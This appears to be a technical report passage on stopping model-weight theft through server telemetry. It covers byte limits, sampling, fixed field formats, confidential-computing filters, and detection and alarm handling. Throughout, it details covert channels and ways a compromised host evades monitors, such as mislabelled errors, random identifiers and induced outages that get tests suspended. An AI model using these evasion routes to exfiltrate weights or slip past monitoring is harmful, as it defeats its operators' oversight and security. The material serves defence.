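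Yildirim is considering a central gateway that would take over the filtering, to lighten the load on each server and send data in better batches. This would also move the sampling out of reach of an intruder on a single server. However, the servers would have to send their unsampled logs to the gateway, which by the company's totals is about 43 MB a second from each of 4,000 servers. Early on, unsampled logs reached the store by mistake and contributed to outages that forced the team to reset its pipelines.

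It is cheaper to leave the sampling on the hosts and put a byte limit on the gateway. Uncompromised hosts then send little, and the gateway stops a compromised host from exceeding the limit. A thief can still use whatever the limit allows, so the operator should set it close to the volume that uncompromised hosts send after sampling.

The rule of keeping every error needs care because the host labels its own log lines. If a collector passes on all errors but only 1 in 10,000 routine lines, a compromised host can bypass the sampling by labeling every line an error. The collector can instead rely on observations from other machines. For example, the API server can detect late, incomplete or missing replies, and the collector can keep the full records of those requests. An intruder could still cause failures to have records kept, but large numbers of failures would be visible to customers.

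Some errors, such as a warning about failing memory, never affect a reply. The collector can pass on a fixed number of log lines for these errors, such as the first ten from each host every hour. At 1.5 kB a line, that allows 360 kB a day per host, however many errors the host reports. The collector can keep the remaining lines inside and count them by type.

### Aggregation

Aggregation replaces many records with a summary, such as a count, an average or a histogram (a count of how many values fall into each range). The summary cannot carry more hidden data than its own size, however much the records contain. For example, a collector that reads everything a host writes and sends out 50 four-byte counts a minute would send 288 kB a day. Even if intruders on 1,000 such hosts could set every bit of every count, they would need more than nine years to send 1 TB.

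The effect is much stronger when the collector combines hosts. One set of 50 counts for the whole fleet comes to 288 kB a day, and at that rate sending 1 TB would take about 9,500 years. A histogram of request times with 20 ranges for each of 30 steps takes up 2.4 kB, or 3.5 MB a day if one is sent every minute. A single set of histograms shared by all hosts would use about a thousandth of the 2.74 GB daily budget that spreads 1 TB over a year, while separate histograms for every host would exceed that budget.

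Combining readings from many hosts can hide faults. If one GPU among 8,000 runs 25 degrees too hot, the average temperature rises by only 0.003 degrees. The collector should therefore send the highest and lowest values as well as the average. Engineers can see from the highest value that some GPU is overheating, then look up which one in the store inside the boundary.

As with sampling, aggregation limits a thief only if a machine outside the host does it. Fluent Bit can count log records and build histograms from them on the host, which helps an uncompromised host save bytes if the operator also removes the original records. Fluent Bit's *Logs to metrics* notes that the feature doesn't change or drop those records, so turning it on without removing them increases the volume.

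### A budget for the example fleet

If the operator of the example fleet accepts a minimum of 100 days to steal 1 TB, up to 10 GB can leave each day. Checked replies could carry 4.8 GB of hidden data, which leaves 5.2 GB for telemetry. The API server writes the request records outside the boundary, so they don't count toward the limit. A collector inside the boundary does the sampling and aggregation, and all sizes are before compression.

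| Telemetry | What leaves | GB per day |
|---|---|---|
| Routine log lines | 1 in 10,000 | 2.6 |
| Traces | 1 request in 10,000, with all its spans | 1.3 |
| Error lines | Up to 10 per host per hour | 0.4 |
| Metrics | Lowest, average and highest value of 10,000 series across the fleet, every 5 minutes | 0.1 |
| Reserve for incidents | | 0.8 |
| All | | 5.2 |

Each day, engineers outside would receive 1.7 million routine lines, 86,400 complete traces and up to 240,000 error lines, which is plenty for many purposes. By compressing the data tenfold first, the collector could send ten times as many routine lines and traces.

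A company with a telemetry store inside the boundary doesn't need to export raw lines. The searches, dashboards and support files estimated earlier would fit within the same 5.2 GB allowance if the dashboards refreshed every five minutes, but would need three times as much if they refreshed every 30 seconds.

The example's weak point is its assumption about the size of the weights. If a thief can compress them 16-fold, 10 GB a day would be enough to remove them in about six days. Without any telemetry, the theft would take 13 days, because the replies would still carry 4.8 GB a day. The operator can get most of that delay and keep the logs by restricting the telemetry's fields. If the restrictions left only a tenth of the telemetry's bytes free for hidden data, the theft would take about 12 days.

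## Restricting what a telemetry record may contain

A stricter format can slow a theft even when the hosts send the same number of records. Halving the uncheckable bits in each record lowers the capacity for hidden data as much as halving the number of records. An operator can reduce these bits by accepting only declared field names, giving each field a short list of allowed values, rounding numbers and times, and removing free text.

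### From a free format to a fixed one

The example host sends 300 spans a second at about 500 bytes each. If nobody checks their contents, they can carry 13 GB of hidden data a day, and 1,000 hosts could use them to send 1 TB in under two hours. The next table shows how much hidden data the spans can still carry when a collector on a separate machine applies a rule to each field.

| Field | Rule | Hidden bits left |
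|---|---|---|
| Host, region, model version | Must match the operator's inventory | 0 |
| Name of the step | One of 30 declared names | 4.9 |
| Trace and span identifiers | Collector issues new ones | 0 |
| Parent span | One of at most 30 spans in the same request | 4.9 |
| Start time | Whole seconds; the current or the previous one | 1 |
| Duration | One of 20 ranges | 4.3 |
| Result | One of four codes | 2 |
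| Everything else, including free text | Collector removes it | 0 |
| All | | 17.1 |

At 17.1 bits a span, the host's spans can carry 56 MB of hidden data a day, so 1,000 hosts would need 18 days to send 1 TB. Engineers still receive every span. If the collector also passes on only 1 request in 10,000, the whole fleet's spans can carry about 6 MB a day, compared with 1.3 GB for the same sample of unrestricted spans in the example fleet's budget.

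A boundary device that only counts bytes cannot distinguish a restricted span from an unrestricted one of the same size. The collector therefore has to send a short encoding of the restricted span, which takes a few bytes plus an identifier if both ends share the list of fields. It should build this record from the accepted values and discard the original, because many formats allow more than one way to write the same value. It also has to cap the number of spans per request, or a compromised host could make up for smaller records by sending more of them.

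Free text is the most important field to restrict. A log line of 1.5 kB can carry up to 12,000 bits, whereas a code from a list of 1,000 known errors carries about 10. If the example host replaced each of its 200 log lines a second with a code, the hidden capacity of its logs would fall from 26 GB a day to 22 MB. Bursell (2023), in *Confidential Computing*, similarly recommended that programs running on untrusted machines use a well-defined set of error states and no free-form messages.

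Operators can keep messages readable by declaring templates for them. In "queue above limit, 212 waiting", only the number varies, and it adds 10 bits if the collector accepts integers from 0 to 1,023. Templates that end in arbitrary text, such as a file name or the message from a failed library call, leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Reissued identifiers

If left unchanged, the random identifiers could carry 221 MB a day, about four times as much as all the restricted fields in the table. The collector can remove that capacity by replacing each identifier with a random one it generates itself. It stores each pair and uses the same replacement wherever the original appears, so the spans of a request stay grouped and each still refers to its parent. A compromised host can falsify those links, so the parent field can still carry 4.9 bits.

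The table is small, at about 300 kB for one minute of the example host's identifiers, or 300 MB for 1,000 hosts. An engineer who finds a slow trace outside the boundary will need the table to look up the original records inside, so the collector should keep the entries for every trace it exports for as long as the store keeps the records. Logs that mention the same request have to go through the same substitution, or engineers can't match them with the spans.

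### A bounded set of metrics

Metrics are easier to restrict than spans because the operator can fix their number, size and timing in advance. Suppose an operator declares 200 metrics, each with at most 16 combinations of labels, for example four request types and four result codes. That makes 3,200 series. If the host sends each one as a 2-byte number once a minute, the hidden capacity is at most

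200 × 16 × 2 / 60 ≈ 107 bytes per second

or 9.2 MB a day. Even if intruders chose every bit, 1,000 hosts would need about 109 days to send 1 TB. The 10,000 unrestricted series in the earlier example would take 2.2 days. Two bytes can distinguish 65,536 levels, more than a temperature or a queue length needs.

| Change | MB per day, one host | Days for 1 TB, 1,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 109 |
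| One more label with 10 values | 92 | 11 |
| 8-byte values | 37 | 27 |
| 1-byte values | 4.6 | 217 |
| Readings every 15 seconds | 37 | 27 |
| Readings every 5 minutes | 1.8 | 543 |

Adding a label does the most damage and is also the change an engineer is most likely to request. The policy should therefore limit the combinations of labels, because they can still multiply even if each label has a list of allowed values.

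Because the receiver already has the order of the series, the host can send only the values, as a block of exactly 6,400 bytes every minute. A simple boundary device can then reject any message that has a different length or arrives at a different time, without parsing the contents. Compressing the block would save some bytes but make its length vary.

Even these modest metrics exceed the budget when every host sends its own. The fleet would send 9.2 GB a day, while the 100-day budget allows 5.2 GB a day for all telemetry. One reading every two minutes would fit, leaving 0.6 GB for everything else. If a thief can shrink the weights 16-fold, the 109 days needed to extract them fall to about a week. Combining metrics across hosts before export is still better wherever engineers don't need separate figures for each machine.

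### Google's Encrypted Zone

Google built Encrypted Zone for companies that want to run closed-source software on sensitive data and let outsiders verify how the software handles that data. One intended workload is a proprietary inference server. According to Google's *System overview*, the server runs in an "opaque isolate", a container with no network access of its own. A small open-source program, the enforcer, handles everything that enters or leaves the container. The container and the enforcer both run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's operating system cannot read it.

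Google's *Observability* describes how the enforcer keeps a compromised workload from using metrics as a covert channel:

1. The isolate produces metrics in OpenTelemetry's format while it handles requests.
2. The enforcer intercepts them on the channel between the isolate and the rest of the system, before they leave the TEE.
3. It compares them with a written policy. It strips out any metric whose name the policy does not declare, and any attribute without a declared and tightly limited set of values. The isolate cannot create new metrics while it runs.
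4. It passes the remaining metrics to the host machine's logging system.

The policy, as Google describes it, covers names and attributes. An operator who wanted to protect weights would also have to limit how precise the values are and how often the host sends them. The 3,200 series in the example above would satisfy such a policy, but if each sent an 8-byte value every second, together they could carry 2.2 GB a day per host. At that rate, 1,000 hosts could send 1 TB in about 11 hours.

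Text output still bypasses the enforcer, because isolates inherit their standard output and error streams from the surrounding container. Google left this gap open to speed up development. In the production version, it intends either to disable these streams or to require a visible "break glass" event before anyone can read them. Developers will be able to export structured error counts instead of text. A break-glass event would show that somebody had opened the logs, but it would not limit how much data they contained. In August 2026, Google's documentation still described the current version as a Developer Preview.

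### Adding noise

Google also plans to add calibrated noise to exported metrics, an approach called differential privacy. It hopes this will let it safely export a wider range of metrics, because a strict list of allowed names and attributes limits what developers can observe, according to Google's *Future directions*. The enforcer, or another audited program, would add random amounts to the combined figures before they left the TEE.

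*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for running AI on or near users' own devices, describes one way to choose the amount. The system draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is

b = Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one query can change the metric, and ε is a privacy parameter that the operator chooses. A smaller ε means more noise. A count that one query can change by 1 gets noise with a scale of 10 if ε is 0.1.

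Noise also lowers hidden capacity. A count between 0 and 1,000 can carry about 10 bits. With noise of scale 10, it can carry about

log₂ 1,000 − log₂ (2 × e × 10) ≈ 4.2 bits

where e is about 2.718. Rounding the count to the nearest 50 has nearly the same effect, leaving 4.4 bits, and is easier to check.

Noise reduces the hidden capacity of a report much more when the report gives a category. To report which of K topics a query belongs to, a device following the proposed standard gives the true topic with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1), and otherwise picks one of the other topics at random. With 16 topics and an ε of 1, only 15% of reports give the true topic, and the hidden capacity of a report falls from 4 bits to about 0.07. Engineers can still estimate the totals from a large number of reports, which devices following the standard send in batches of at least 1,000. But each device adds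 its own noise, so a compromised device could leave it out. On a serving host, the noise has to come from a program or machine the intruder does not control.

Google expects noise to fully remove the risk of covert exfiltration, but the mathematical guarantee is only that nobody can infer from the metrics whether any one user's data was included. This doesn't cover weights, because they are not one user's data and a compromised server could falsify the figures for every query it handles. An operator would still have to calculate how much data the metrics could leak, as above, and count it against the output cap. Noise also makes the metrics less useful to engineers, since noise with a scale of 10 hides a rise from two errors to five.

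### Filters built to protect users' data

Most published designs protect users' prompts from the company running the servers. One example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that need a larger model than an Apple device can run. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no remote shell, interactive debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only structured logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave a server, and several independent layers of review check for user data. A program called splunkloggingd filters the logs. Apple announced in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* that it was publishing the program's source code, and said the program is meant to protect against "accidental data disclosure".

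Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a similar filter in more detail, in the system that summarizes and drafts WhatsApp messages. Each text log line goes both to an unfiltered file that stays inside the TEE and to a program that exports the line only if it matches an approved pattern. The owners of each service write the patterns, and Meta builds them into the software image that the servers run. Operating-system logs never leave the TEE. Processor and memory metrics cover the whole virtual machine, not individual programs, and Meta limits their time resolution.

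The services' numeric counters, however, leave the TEE unfiltered. Meta considers this safe because the counters contain no user data, and service owners review which ones to export. That is reasonable for privacy, but weights are also numbers, and a compromised service can report them in place of the real counts. An operator protecting weights therefore has to restrict numbers as strictly as text.

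Protecting privacy and protecting weights also differ in scale. A single leaked prompt can harm a user, so a privacy filter has to get every record right. A few bytes of weights are worthless, so the total leaked across all hosts over months matters instead. A filter that lets out thousands of harmless counters every second may protect privacy well but do nothing to protect the weights, while a strict byte budget could protect the weights and still let out part of somebody's medical history every minute.

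Where the filter should run also depends on whether it has to stop mistakes or an intruder. A filter in the application's own code may be enough to catch a prompt that a programmer logs by accident. Meta uses this approach for structured logs, mainly to remove sensitive data from error reports. But an intruder who controls the application also controls that filter. Google's *Encrypted Zone*, the product's overview page, promises protection from both intentional exfiltration and accidental leakage, which is why Google separates the enforcer from the workload.

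NVIDIA's reference design for proprietary models is closer to the problem of stolen weights, because the model's owner wants to keep it from whoever runs the machines. NVIDIA says operators should receive "enough signal to debug availability, not enough to reconstruct confidential payloads". Some of the design's records would suit a fixed format. When a machine asks for a decryption key, the security log records the identity of the workload, a digest of its software, the policy version, the decision, the time and the reason for any failure. An outside verifier can check almost all of these. However, NVIDIA makes the model provider responsible for keeping secrets out of debugging traces. That relies on the provider's software working as intended, which it would not do after an intruder had taken over the inference process.

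### What secure boot and attestation add

Encrypted Zone, Private Cloud Compute and Meta's system all filter telemetry on the machine that produces it. An intruder who controls all the software on that machine can switch the filter off. Secure boot and attestation make it harder for an intruder to gain that control. With secure boot, a machine starts only software that has a valid signature. With attestation, the hardware signs a measurement, which is a digest of the software it has started, and another machine compares the measurement with the expected value.

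The operator can make access to the weights depend on that comparison. In NVIDIA's design, a separate service releases production keys only to software with an approved measurement. If the weights arrive encrypted, a machine with a modified filter can't decrypt them. Staff can restart or replace a failed workload in an emergency, but if they change a measured component, the service withholds the keys until someone reviews, approves and registers the new measurement.

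The measurement describes the software as it was at the start, so it doesn't change if an intruder later breaks in through a flaw in the running inference server. A separate enforcer still helps, because the intruder has to find a second flaw to get past it. But *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) and Google's *Technology dependencies* both point out that the TEE itself does not restrict what the software inside it sends over the network. The operator has to make sure that data can leave only through the filter.

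Attestation can also miss things that affect the software. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues found before launch, including eight high-severity ones. The measurement did not cover some configuration data, so a malicious insider could have changed how the system behaved while its attestation still looked valid. The system also relied on the firmware's own report of its patch level and accepted old attestations as new. Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits blamed the implementation rather than the basic idea of TEEs, but thought other companies were likely to make the same mistakes.

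It is also harder for outsiders to verify which filter is running. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that researchers cannot rebuild Apple's programs from source and confirm that the results match. They also found that the live servers skipped a signature check on access tokens that appears in the published code. The tokens have nothing to do with logging, but the case shows that published source code does not prove what a server does. An AI company guarding its own weights can verify the filter more easily, because it can build the filter itself and compare the digests.

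Apple doesn't rely on TEEs alone. In June 2026 it began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that outsiders must also be able to verify the firmware and the host's operating system. Attestation for components that could leak user data if compromised uses hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

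The order of a machine's startup steps can also affect what its logs might leak. Meta's servers send out unfiltered logs during a setup phase, which ends once the machine has created its encryption keys and tied them to its attestation. User messages are safe during this phase because no user can send one until it ends. Model weights would be safe only if the machine received them after the phase, which repeats at every restart.

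A strict filter is a small program, so the operator can run it in two places. An attested copy on the host catches mistakes early and reduces network traffic. A second copy on a separate collector still applies the rules to the host's records if an intruder controls the host.

### Faults that need an undeclared field

A fixed format works only for questions that somebody thought of in advance. Suppose replies slow down only when prompts in one language arrive together with very long prompts. The declared metrics show that replies are slow, but they can't show why if nobody declared a field for language.

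In an ordinary service, an engineer can add a log line and have an answer within minutes. On Meta's servers, the engineer has to change the filter's code, pass a review and wait for a new software image. Under NVIDIA's rules, the new image would also need an approved measurement before it could receive production keys. These delays are part of the protection, since an intruder with an engineer's account would face them too, but they lengthen outages.

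Other debugging tools are limited as well. Encrypted Zone lets operators measure how the enforcer uses the processor, but bars them from profiling the workload or copying its memory. Meta offers a small set of remote diagnostic commands, some with rate limits, and omits parts of crash reports that might contain user data. Bursell saw a stark choice between restricting debugging to almost nothing and accepting that confidentiality is nearly impossible to ensure. He suggested allowing free-form messages during testing on local machines, allowing only fixed messages when staging on outside hardware, and never using the weaker rules in production.

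That works for faults that engineers can reproduce in a test. For other faults, a telemetry store inside the boundary can keep the undeclared fields, and engineers can search them there or obtain a temporary exception. The record of what an exception lets out could follow the system of Shiina and colleagues, which saves the exact contents, recipient and stated reason of each disclosure of user data before the data leaves. Saving these records added 0.44% to the time that AI agents took on a set of test tasks. The record does not limit what leaves. Shiina and colleagues assume that a company would avoid hiding data in its disclosures because someone might examine them later, but a thief who already had the weights would have less reason to care.

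An operator can also declare a few spare metrics in advance and let engineers decide during an outage what each one measures. Ten spares with the same 16 combinations of labels would add 0.46 MB a day per host, or 5% of the hidden capacity in the worked example. The filter can pass them all the time, so nobody has to loosen the rules during an incident.

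## Detecting hidden data in telemetry

Even strictly formatted telemetry can carry some hidden data, so an operator can also test the records for signs of it. A volume test measures how much a host sends, a consistency test compares its records with facts known from outside the host, and a content test measures how random the records look. Like the limits and filters, all three tests have to run outside the host. Thiergart and colleagues want organizations to account for bandwidth, analyse traffic profiles and monitor for steganography (data hidden inside innocent-looking data), but their draft gives no thresholds for any of these.

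### Volume tests

A volume test compares a host's telemetry with its own past and with that of hosts that run the same model and software release and receive similar requests. Most telemetry grows with traffic, so the test should use bytes per request, which is about 86 kB for the example host. Comparing the host with its past catches sudden changes, and comparing it with the other hosts shows whether their traffic also changed that day.

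The test detects only what exceeds normal variation. Suppose the bytes per request normally vary with a standard deviation of 5%, and the operator sets the alarm at four standard deviations, or 20%. One host could then send an extra 15 GB a day without triggering it, and 1,000 hosts could together send 1 TB in under two hours. An intruder who controls all the hosts also shifts the average that the operator compares them with.

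Volume tests work much better on streams whose size should never vary. If a host's metrics always arrive as one 6,400-byte block per minute, a single extra byte is suspicious. But no volume test can detect false values that replace true ones of the same length.

### Consistency tests

The gateway records how many requests it sent to each host, when it sent them and how long each reply took. If it sent 36,000 requests in an hour and the host's spans describe 37,000, the host is faulty or falsifying its telemetry. The operator can also check that the steps of a request fit within the reply time the gateway measured, and that the load a host reports is consistent with the reading on its power meter.

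Exact matching would raise too many alarms, because networks lose records. If 1 span in 10,000 goes missing, the example host's total falls short by about two spans a minute. Lost records can't cause a surplus, so the operator can tolerate small shortfalls and investigate every surplus that remains after the collector removes duplicates.

These tests miss any false value within the tolerance and any field that no other machine can check. For example, a host can send the right number of log lines and put anything in their free text.

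### Content tests

Content tests work because honest telemetry is repetitive, while compressed or encrypted data looks random. The operator can measure the entropy of the bytes, or compress the records and see how much they shrink. The idea dates back to at least 2011, when Wang, Han and Fang, in *Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression*, built a grammar of normal log sequences and scored each new sequence by how much longer it made the grammar.

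Suppose normal logs shrink k-fold, and incompressible data replaces a fraction f of the bytes. The compressed size then rises by

f × (k − 1)

Character.AI's logs compress about 15-fold on average. If incompressible hidden data replaced 5% of the bytes, the compressed size would rise by 0.05 × 14 = 0.70, or 70%. For the example host, which writes 26 GB of log lines a day, the compressed size would go from 1.7 to 2.9 GB. The uncompressed size would stay the same, so a volume test on the uncompressed logs would not detect the change.

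The 5% is 1.3 GB a day per host. At that rate, 1,000 hosts could send 1 TB in about 18 hours, so the operator needs to detect much smaller changes. If the compressed size normally varies by up to 10% and the alarm threshold has to be higher than that, a thief can replace about 0.7% of the bytes without triggering it. It would then take 1,000 hosts five days to send 1 TB.

Testing each field separately makes the test more sensitive. According to ClickHouse, some of Character.AI's fields shrink 10-fold when compressed and others up to 50-fold. In a field that shrinks 50-fold, replacing 5% of the bytes with incompressible data more than triples the compressed size.

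The test fails on random identifiers. They don't compress, so k in the formula is 1 and the rise is zero, however many of them a thief replaces with encrypted data. No other statistic would do better, because nobody without the key can distinguish well-encrypted data from random numbers. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) states the general rule, taken from earlier theory, that a hidden channel is detectable only to the extent that its data differ statistically from innocent data. An operator therefore has to remove random identifiers or have the collector reissue them.

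### From screening text to re-running requests

In 2024 Karvonen proposed using a small language model to check everything leaving the inference servers. The model would score outgoing text by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, and the operator would block or flag text with a high score. Readers objected that a thief could hide data in natural-sounding text. They also argued that an operator would do better to compress the text and lower the output limit, because only predictable text passes the filter and predictable text compresses well. The reply was that the filter would still reduce how much data each message could hide, though nobody in the discussion had figures.

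Rinberg and colleagues, including Karvonen, took a similar view of the filter in 2025. They called it a low-overhead first defence that leaves a large gap, since a capable thief can stick to word changes that keep the perplexity low. Their own method is a consistency test that re-runs requests on a trusted server.

That test produces many weak signals, because honest replies also differ slightly from their re-runs. In October 2026 Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues published a way to combine them. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each reply. The factor is above 1 if the reply contains a mismatch that numerical noise rarely causes, and slightly below 1 otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm on one stream of replies is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that honest replies keep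 behaving as they did during calibration.

The monitor was tested on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each test. It raised no false alarms, but the streams reused a small pool of replies, so this result is weak evidence about rare events. Detection varied widely when the thief knew the seed. The monitor caught every stream that leaked 0.036 bits per token from Llama-3.2-3B, but only 1.7% of those that leaked 0.046 bits per token from OLMoE-1B-7B, whose honest replies are noisier.

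A similar score would suit telemetry, where a steady excess over thousands of records is strong evidence of hidden data even though one odd record is not. The operator would have to calibrate the score for each kind of record.

### Evidence from logs and DNS

Most research on logs is about detecting faults and break-ins, not hidden data. *CLAD* (Tang and Yang, 2026) comes closest to the compression test. It describes a neural network trained to judge groups of 100 log lines from their compressed bytes alone, on the principle that normal lines compress into regular patterns and unusual ones disrupt them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, averaged 0.9909 out of 1 across five datasets. But the network learned from labeled anomalies, and no operator has a collection of logs containing stolen weights to train on.

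For metrics, the closest work is on industrial machines that exchange the same few messages in a fixed cycle. *Anomaly Detection in Cyclic Communication in OT Protocols* (Smolarczyk, Plamowski et al., 2023) reported that its methods were effective against hidden command channels in such traffic.

The best measurements of hidden data come from the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Companies can hardly block these lookups, and thieves have hidden stolen data in the names they look up. *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) compressed each machine's lookups to each domain, including their timing, and treated the smallest compressed size as an upper bound on the hidden data. In trials with known amounts of hidden data, the estimates were 5 to 11% too high.

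Applied to 230 billion real lookups, the method found 59 confirmed hidden channels. At three sites where individual machines could be separated, it flagged any domain to which one machine might have sent more than 4 kB in a day. Of the 833 domains flagged over several years, two were hidden channels that staff had set up to get free Wi-Fi, four were linked to malware, and nearly all the rest were legitimate services or misconfigured machines. Analysts at the two busier sites still had only about one or two investigations a week, because they never had to judge the same domain twice. Counting bytes alone would have produced 200 times as many alerts. Lowering the threshold from 4 kB to 256 bytes would have increased the workload about 50-fold.

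In *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*, Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai (2023) measured the trade-off between false alarms and sensitivity. They added simulated data thefts to the real traffic from 1,300 of about 130,000 machines. The last column of the table applies their results to 1,000 serving hosts that each leak just under the detectable rate.

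| Allowed false-alarm rate per machine | Smallest detectable leak, bytes per second | Infected machines detected | Time for 1 TB, 1,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 100% | 45 years |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100% | 6.3 years |
| 0.01% | 65 | 98–100% | 178 days |
| 0.001% | 275 | 92–100% | 42 days |

In a separate run on three weeks of real traffic, the method raised 17 alerts, two of which were correct. One was a security company's simulated theft, and the other was a service that deliberately sends internet traffic through DNS.

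These results apply only partly to telemetry. Stealing 1 TB from 1,000 hosts in 100 days takes 116 bytes a second from each, well within the range that the DNS method can detect, because a machine normally sends very little new information to any one domain through DNS. The example host's logs all go to one place and amount to 20 kB a second even after compression, so the same leak would add only 0.6%. The DNS figures are a better guide to telemetry that the operator has already cut down to a few short, fixed fields.

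Other published accuracies are probably too optimistic for either setting. In *Domainator*, Petrov, Ruffing and colleagues (2025) list DNS detectors with reported accuracies from 95% to 100%, but observe that studies of such detectors almost exclusively use academic tools and barely address real malware.

Some of the DNS findings are still useful for telemetry. *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022) found that a detector trained only on normal traffic caught unfamiliar attacks better than one trained on both normal and malicious examples, which is encouraging for an operator who has only normal telemetry to learn from. Security software caused many of the false alarms. In *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017), where the false alarm rate was below 2 in 100,000, most false alarms were legitimate exchanges of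 data such as antivirus lookups. Security programs on serving hosts send similar random-looking file digests, so an operator should expect these digests to set off content tests.

### False alarms across 1,000 hosts

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when a test runs often on many machines. The next table gives the daily number for 1,000 honest hosts.

| Tests of each host | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate | 0.01% error rate |
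|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 14,400 | 1,440 | 144 |
| Every hour | 240 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Every day | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Real thefts are rare, so most alarms will be false even with a good test. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 hosts daily with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. An intruder controls one host for ten days in a year, and the test catches it on all ten days. The operator gets ten correct alarms and about 365 false ones that year. Hourly testing would multiply both numbers by 24 and leave the proportion unchanged.

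Ozery and colleagues considered 15 false alerts a week practical. If 1,000 hosts are each tested hourly, at most about 1 test in 11,000 can raise a false alert. Tang and Yang's method would raise too many, despite its high score. If 5% of their groups of log lines were anomalous and both components of the score were 99%, about 1 normal group in 1,900 would raise a false alert. The example host writes two such groups a second, so 1,000 hosts would produce about 91,000 false alerts a day.

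For the replies, Rinberg and colleagues give the error rate as below 10⁻² in their abstract but as 10⁻² percent in the body, which is a hundred times lower. If the operator re-ran 1 in 10,000 of the example fleet's replies, the lower rate would mean about 4,300 wrongly flagged tokens a day and the higher rate about 430,000. Both are too many to investigate one by one, which is why pooling the evidence matters. If the operator applies the 1% false-alarm guarantee of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues to each host, it should expect at most ten false alarms from 1,000 hosts, as long as the calibration holds.

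Requiring two different tests to agree also reduces false alarms. If each test has a 0.1% false alarm rate and their errors are independent, testing 1,000 hosts every hour produces about one false alarm every six weeks. In practice, a single fault often sets off several tests at once, so false alarms would be more frequent than that. Requiring agreement also misses any theft that only one of the tests can detect.

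Not every flagged record needs an investigation. Karvonen suggested letting flagged replies through up to a small daily limit, since stealing 2 TB of weights at 100 MB a day would take 20,000 days. For telemetry, the collector can keep flagged records inside the boundary and alert a person only when a host produces an unusually large number of them.

### Software releases and outages

The false-alarm rates above apply only while normal behavior stays the same, and releases, outages and misconfigurations can all change it. A software release can change the number of log lines, their wording and how well they compress on every host within minutes. During an outage, programs retry failed requests and write errors they have never written before. Paxson and colleagues found one misconfigured client or group of clients that made more than 60,000 lookups of just 33 names.

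Before a release, an operator can run it on test machines that hold no weights and use their telemetry as the new baseline. During the rollout, the operator should compare each host only with others on the same version. ClickHouse describes how Character.AI's engineers trace new errors to a specific version soon after deployment. For a security test, the operator should get the version from its own deployment records, not from the host.

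A drawback of recalibrating the replay monitor for each weekly release is that the allowance of ten false alarms starts again every week. Letting a baseline update itself from live data is also risky, because a slow leak would gradually become part of the baseline. The operator can avoid this by keeping the test machines' baseline for comparison.

Outages are harder to handle because operators can't rehearse all of them. Consistency tests remain the most reliable during an outage, since the gateway still has a count of the requests it sent. The operator may have to suspend some content tests until the fault is over, and an intruder can cause a fault to get those tests suspended.

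### Why a byte limit still matters

A byte limit keeps working when a detection test is suspended, badly calibrated or unable to tell random data from encrypted data. If detection fails for a day, the 5.2 GB daily budget worked out earlier still limits the example fleet's telemetry to about 0.5% of the size of a 1 TB model.

The limit also gives slow tests time to work. One DNS detector that Ozery and colleagues examined can take up to six hours to raise an alarm. Under the same budget, 1,000 hosts could send only 1.3 GB in that time.

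### What an alarm should trigger

Because most alarms will be false, the immediate response should be automatic and cause little disruption. The collector can stop exporting the host's logs and traces, send out only security events and a few counts, and keep the full records inside the boundary as evidence. Customers notice nothing, and a false alarm leaves engineers without a few hours of logs from one machine.

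An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new release, a known fault or a change in customers' requests. The evidence should come from the gateway, switch and power meter where possible. The analyst can also re-run a larger sample of the host's recent requests.

If no explanation turns up, the operator should stop sending requests to the host, cut its network connections and preserve its memory and disk for investigators. A clean machine can take over the work, but before it receives the weights, it should pass attestation and the operator should replace any keys and passwords the old host could read. Other hosts may show the same signs, so the team should search the whole fleet and lower the shared byte limit until the search is finished.

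The team also has to estimate how much data the thief could already have. If one host had a limit of 27 MB a day and may have been compromised for 30 days, at most 0.8 GB left through its telemetry, which is under 0.1% of a 1 TB model. If the whole fleet may have been compromised for that long, up to 156 GB could have left, more than twice the size of the same model compressed 16-fold. In that case the operator should assume that the weights may have been stolen, freeze exports from the telemetry store and find out who has read from it.
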